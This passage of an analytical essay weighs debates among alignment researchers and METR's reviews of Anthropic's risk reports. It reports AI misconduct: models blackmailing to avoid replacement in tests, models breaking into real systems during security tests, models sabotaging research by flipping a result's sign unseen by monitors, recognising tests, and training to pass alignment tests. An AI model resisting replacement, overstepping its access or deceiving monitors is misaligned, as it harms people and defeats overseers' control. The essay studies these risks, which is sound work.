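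He admits that such a rule is hard to balance. If it is too weak, the AI will break it for a large enough gain, and if it is too strong, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. He still thinks it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs with alien drives to refuse power. His argument undermines the book's near-certainty but does not show that imperfect alignment is safe. Alien drives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and the book's conclusion depends on that behaviour being predictably fatal.

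Carlsmith and the book's authors, Yudkowsky and Soares, still disagree about whether refusals learned in safe situations will hold in dangerous ones. Carlsmith proposes training AIs on one set of choices and testing them on very different ones. He also thinks people who count bad behaviour by current models as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that current behaviour is weak evidence of how an AI will behave when it is smarter and has far more options. Carlsmith's tests could show how well refusals carry over to new tasks, but none of them would give the AI a real chance to take over.

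### Bargains and second thoughts

Other writers would rather make takeover less attractive to AIs than rely on refusals. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, MacAskill proposed training AIs to be very risk averse, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that would let people make credible contracts with them. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly argues that developers should satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, so that the AI has less reason to seize power to satisfy them itself.

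In terms of Carlsmith's four factors, risk aversion makes failure worse for the AI, and payment makes good behaviour more satisfying. Bensinger had already argued in 2025 that an AI that hates risk might still seize power, because leaving humans in charge seems riskier. Humans might, for example, build a rival AI that cares less about risk. Payment has a similar weakness, since an AI with an open-ended preference could always want more than people offer. The proposals therefore look more promising for AIs that want limited things and might lose a fight than for the superintelligence in the book.

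The writer of the newsletter Changing Lanes has moved slightly towards the book's position. He had argued that the book never established that a capable AI must come to want things, but when he reposted his review, he added that a recent Anthropic report suggested this might be starting to happen. In the report's experiment, models graded transcripts positively about 74 percent of the time when told that a negative grade would get the transcript's author "punished", but only 3 percent of the time when told that a positive grade would. The models seem to have chosen their grades partly for the consequences, which is some evidence that they act on preferences about what happens to others. But sparing someone punishment is a very human preference, and the book's argument depends on AIs having strange preferences that they would take over the world to satisfy.

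## Alignment researchers on present models, 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics were mostly arguing about AIs that nobody has built yet. Two researchers at Anthropic have written about the models they already work with, and their titles seem to conflict. Evan Hubinger published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025, and Jan Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, subtitled "But it increasingly looks solvable", in January 2026.

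Hubinger adapted his essay from a document he wrote for colleagues, and he thanks Leike, among others, for discussions and comments. So the two probably had a good idea of how far they agreed. Like Carnap and Quine, they may look like opponents only to people who compare their publications.

### The essays without "hard", "solved" and "solvable"

The table restates both essays without the three disputed words.

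| | Hubinger | Leike |
|---|---|---|
| Present models | Most behave well, and people can easily detect the bad behaviour that remains | They behaved much better by the end of 2025 than in the middle of it, often because of simple changes to their training |
| Future models | People will be unable to check everything that AIs smarter than themselves do, and some kinds of training may produce AIs that seek power | People will not understand many of the things that superhuman AIs do, so many present methods will not work in the same way |
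| Remaining work | Build AIs that do alignment research, but also have people study the problems that present models do not yet pose | Build an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it |

Leike's evidence about present models comes mainly from automated auditing. One AI tries to make the model misbehave by putting it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown it could prevent by harming people. Another AI judges the result. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was far better aligned than Claude Opus 4, released that May. Many earlier models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being replaced. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the rate fell to almost zero.

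Models might do well on such tests only because they recognise them. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested, and removed that data. The final model noticed tests less often and also behaved better, so Leike concluded that test recognition explained little of the improvement.

Hubinger accepts that present models are good but thinks they have not yet run into the main difficulties. In early 2024, he listed three ways in which training could produce a misaligned AI, and estimated how likely each was to be catastrophic:

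- Training a large model only to predict text might be enough. This is the estimate that he has since lowered to 1 to 5 percent.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for good results, might favour a badly behaved character that the model can play. He put this at 10 to 15 percent.
- Rewarding an AI for long-term results in the real world, such as running a profitable company, might favour agents that gather money and power and hide their goals. He put this at 20 to 25 percent.

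His essay gives no new figures for the last two. If they still stand and the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic lies between

1 − 0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 29 percent and 1 − 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.75 ≈ 39 percent.

Hubinger doesn't combine these estimates, and they leave out the separate problem of supervising AIs smarter than people. But someone with these estimates could reasonably say that alignment looks solvable. One commenter took Hubinger's whole essay to mean that alignment is hard and unsolved but "we are on pretty good track to solve it", which is close to Leike's title and subtitle combined.

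Leike could accept Hubinger's title too. He says aligning a superintelligence may be extremely difficult, and he calls supervising superhuman AIs "the hard problem of alignment". He is optimistic about a different task, building an AI that can do alignment research for us. The conflict between the titles is therefore almost entirely verbal.

### What they still disagree about

Hubinger and Leike draw different lessons from 2025. Leike had been nervous that much more reinforcement learning would make models deceptive, and he thinks there is now solid evidence that developers can manage this risk. Hubinger thinks developers had hardly begun the training that worries him most, because few tasks rewarded models for pursuing long-term goals in the real world. Leike might agree with Hubinger on this point, since he says the increase in reinforcement learning is far from finished, and still find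 the results so far more reassuring than Hubinger does.

Later events favour Hubinger's caution. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that after a wave of incidents involving misaligned behaviour, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety. This suggests that the good results of 2025 were a poor guide to how models would behave after another half-year of training. It doesn't refute Leike, who had warned that continued progress wasn't guaranteed.

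Leike and Hubinger also disagree about how much an AI that does alignment research would simplify the problem. Leike argues that human researchers will be able to understand the work of an AI about as good as they are, because alignment research is their own field. He says this AI could find a way to align superintelligence if humans could. Hubinger calls the plan to use such an AI very good, but thinks people may have to solve some of the later problems before they can trust it. He also expects people to still be doing much of the research when those problems arrive, and thinks a race could leave no time to do everything at the end.

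Hubinger's main fear is sabotage. A misaligned AI that couldn't take over the world might still help design its successor, and it could make the successor loyal to it rather than to people. He suggests that it could spoil some research just by flipping the sign of a result, which takes so little reasoning that people reading its written thoughts might see nothing wrong.

A commenter under Leike's essay described a danger that involves no bad intentions. Human scientists correct each other partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model did most of the research, they would tend to share errors of judgement, and nobody independent would be there to notice. The commenter added that people can't check each of these judgements, because a model makes dozens of them every time it writes code or chooses what to plot. The commenter also worried that such errors will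 become more common as models surpass people, because the models will have less human work to learn good judgement from.

The remaining substantive question between Hubinger and Leike is how reliably people can check the work of an AI that is as good at research as they are. It is hard to tell how far apart the two are, because Leike gives no probabilities. Researchers could make some progress on this question by training AIs to sabotage experiments and testing whether reviewers notice. Hubinger recommends studying deliberately misaligned models of this kind, because their makers know what there is to find.

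### Does the gap between models grow?

Hubinger has a clearer disagreement with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is on track. In a comment under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso argued that an aligned AI can help people align the next one, which will be only slightly smarter. If this works every time, people never have to align an AI much smarter than the last one.

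Hubinger thought it might work, but objected that progress is exponential, so each new model improves on its predecessor by more than the previous one did. Another commenter asked what units he was using. One common measure of AI ability is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If four successive models manage tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gaps between them grow when measured in hours but stay the same when measured in doublings. The commenter pointed out that models' ratings on a scale like the one used for chess players had also been rising in a roughly straight line.

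People who argue about whether the gap is growing may therefore be measuring the same facts on different scales. Without using the word "gap", they can ask whether each model will be able to catch the next one's faults, which neither scale measures. Hubinger agreed that the measurement was tricky, but still thought the range of tasks AIs can do was growing roughly exponentially.

Garriga-Alonso said that the wider disagreement wasn't "reducible to 1-5 double cruxes", but offered some candidates anyway. He would think much worse of his position if any of these turned out to be false:

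- People will need less and less effort to align each new model, and its values will not drift far from those of the last.
- Models will keep improving at a roughly steady rate as people perceive it, apart from perhaps one or two jumps.
- Models that seem aligned will not produce false safety research without leaving visible signs of it in their reasoning.

Hubinger's worry about sabotage is a direct challenge to the last claim, so that claim is the best candidate for a double crux. He didn't say how much more optimistic he would be if the claim were true.

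Garriga-Alonso's evidence for the first included an experiment in which non-experts answered questions with an AI's help and did better than either could alone. Another commenter replied that this probably worked because the people and the AI were good at different things, which may stop being true when AIs are better at everything. A researcher who had done follow-up work agreed. In that work, people were less likely to answer correctly if they talked to the AI for more than one turn. This suggests that many did well by trusting the AI when they were unsure, which is of little use for supervising an AI that might be lying.

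### The same rating for different reasons

People can also hide a disagreement by using the same words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment as low as of 15 July. The company had called this risk "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR assessed the argument behind the new rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. It agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

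Anthropic's argument gives a larger role to alignment and safeguards. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, so finding none is evidence that there was none. Anthropic adds that it would probably stop most kinds of harm before they became catastrophic.

Jurkovic and colleagues found this "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

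METR and Anthropic agree, for different reasons, that Anthropic's July models would very probably not cause a catastrophe. Both can say this without the words "risk" and "low", and they seem to mean the same thing by their words. So their agreement is about the world, not what Chalmers calls verbal agreement.

The difference will matter when models become more capable. In this invented example, two reviewers estimate how likely a model is to be severely misaligned, how likely it would then be to have the ability to cause a catastrophe, and how likely safeguards would be to fail:

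| | Misaligned | Able to cause a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if ability rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who trusts the alignment work | 5% | 20% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Reviewer who trusts the model's limits | 40% | 1% | 50% | 0.2% | 16% |

They give the same estimate today, but their estimates for a more capable model differ by a factor of 20. The actual difference between METR and Anthropic is less clear-cut, because Anthropic's claim about evading oversight also concerns what its models can't do. But METR's agreement about July's models gives little reassurance about much stronger ones.

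People who agree that the risk is "low" may still agree only in words. "Low" can mean one in a hundred to one person and one in ten thousand to another, much as the CIA's analysts meant very different things by "serious possibility". Anyone who reads "low risk" as "well aligned" would also agree with METR only in words.

METR's other reviews show a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment in a model that might recognize it was being tested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more private data. METR again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of danger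 from AI that speeds up AI research.

### Are present models "aligned"?

A dispute over whether to call present models aligned is a metalinguistic negotiation if the parties accept each other's account of the models but still disagree about whether the word applies. Hubinger's argument with Yudkowsky is not a metalinguistic negotiation, although it looks like one.

Hubinger praised Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, by comparing what it and an ordinary person would each want if they knew more and had reflected further. He said he would probably prefer what Claude would want, though it would be close. Yudkowsky replied that the model had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching a typical human in this respect.

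Part of this gap comes from how each of them imagined the reflection. Hubinger expected Claude to defer to what humans would want after reflecting. A commenter objected that, on this view, a rock with "just ask Evan" written on it would do even better. Yudkowsky similarly said that if the process could consult humanity, Claude 3 Opus would need about 30 bits of extra instructions to reach the right answer, and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, would need about 31. The right answer would then come almost entirely from the process rather than from Claude's own values.

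Even after ruling out deferring to humans, Hubinger and Yudkowsky disagree about what happens inside current models. Yudkowsky thinks Claude is a character played by something with strange preferences of its own, none of which would lead to anything humane. Hubinger says he does not believe current models are secretly very misaligned. This disagreement is substantive, and researchers who can look inside models may eventually help settle it.

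The writer plex's complaint about AI companies is closer to a negotiation over what "aligned" should mean. plex can accept everything Hubinger says about how present models behave, and Hubinger already agrees that the problem will probably become much harder. They could still disagree about whether the word should describe a helpful chatbot or only a mind that would stay safe if it became superintelligent. The choice matters because it may affect what people do. Garriga-Alonso, for example, told Anthropic's researchers to keep going but said that everyone else should "go do something else". If that is a mistake, calling present models aligned could make it more common. But refusing to call any model aligned would make it harder to credit developers for real improvements.

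Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

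According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", but later retreated from this claim. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

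Nobody in this exchange denied that the break-ins happened, so it looks like an argument about a word. Let misaligned₁ mean doing things that the developers and users did not intend, and misaligned₂ mean having goals that conflict with theirs. The models' behaviour was clearly misaligned₁, and the letter denied only that this was evidence that the models were misaligned₂. A member of Congress could easily miss the difference and conclude that nothing was wrong with the models.

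But the letter also made a factual claim about what had caused the behaviour. Testers can check this by seeing whether a model would do the same thing without the mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides some evidence. It examines a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. An accidental internet connection can't explain those runs, but they don't show that the model had hostile goals. It may just have been too eager to finish the task.

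Regulators would need a definition of "alignment" they could check, whichever side won the argument about the word. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests. If a law accepted such scores as proof of alignment, a company could comply by training its models to pass the tests.
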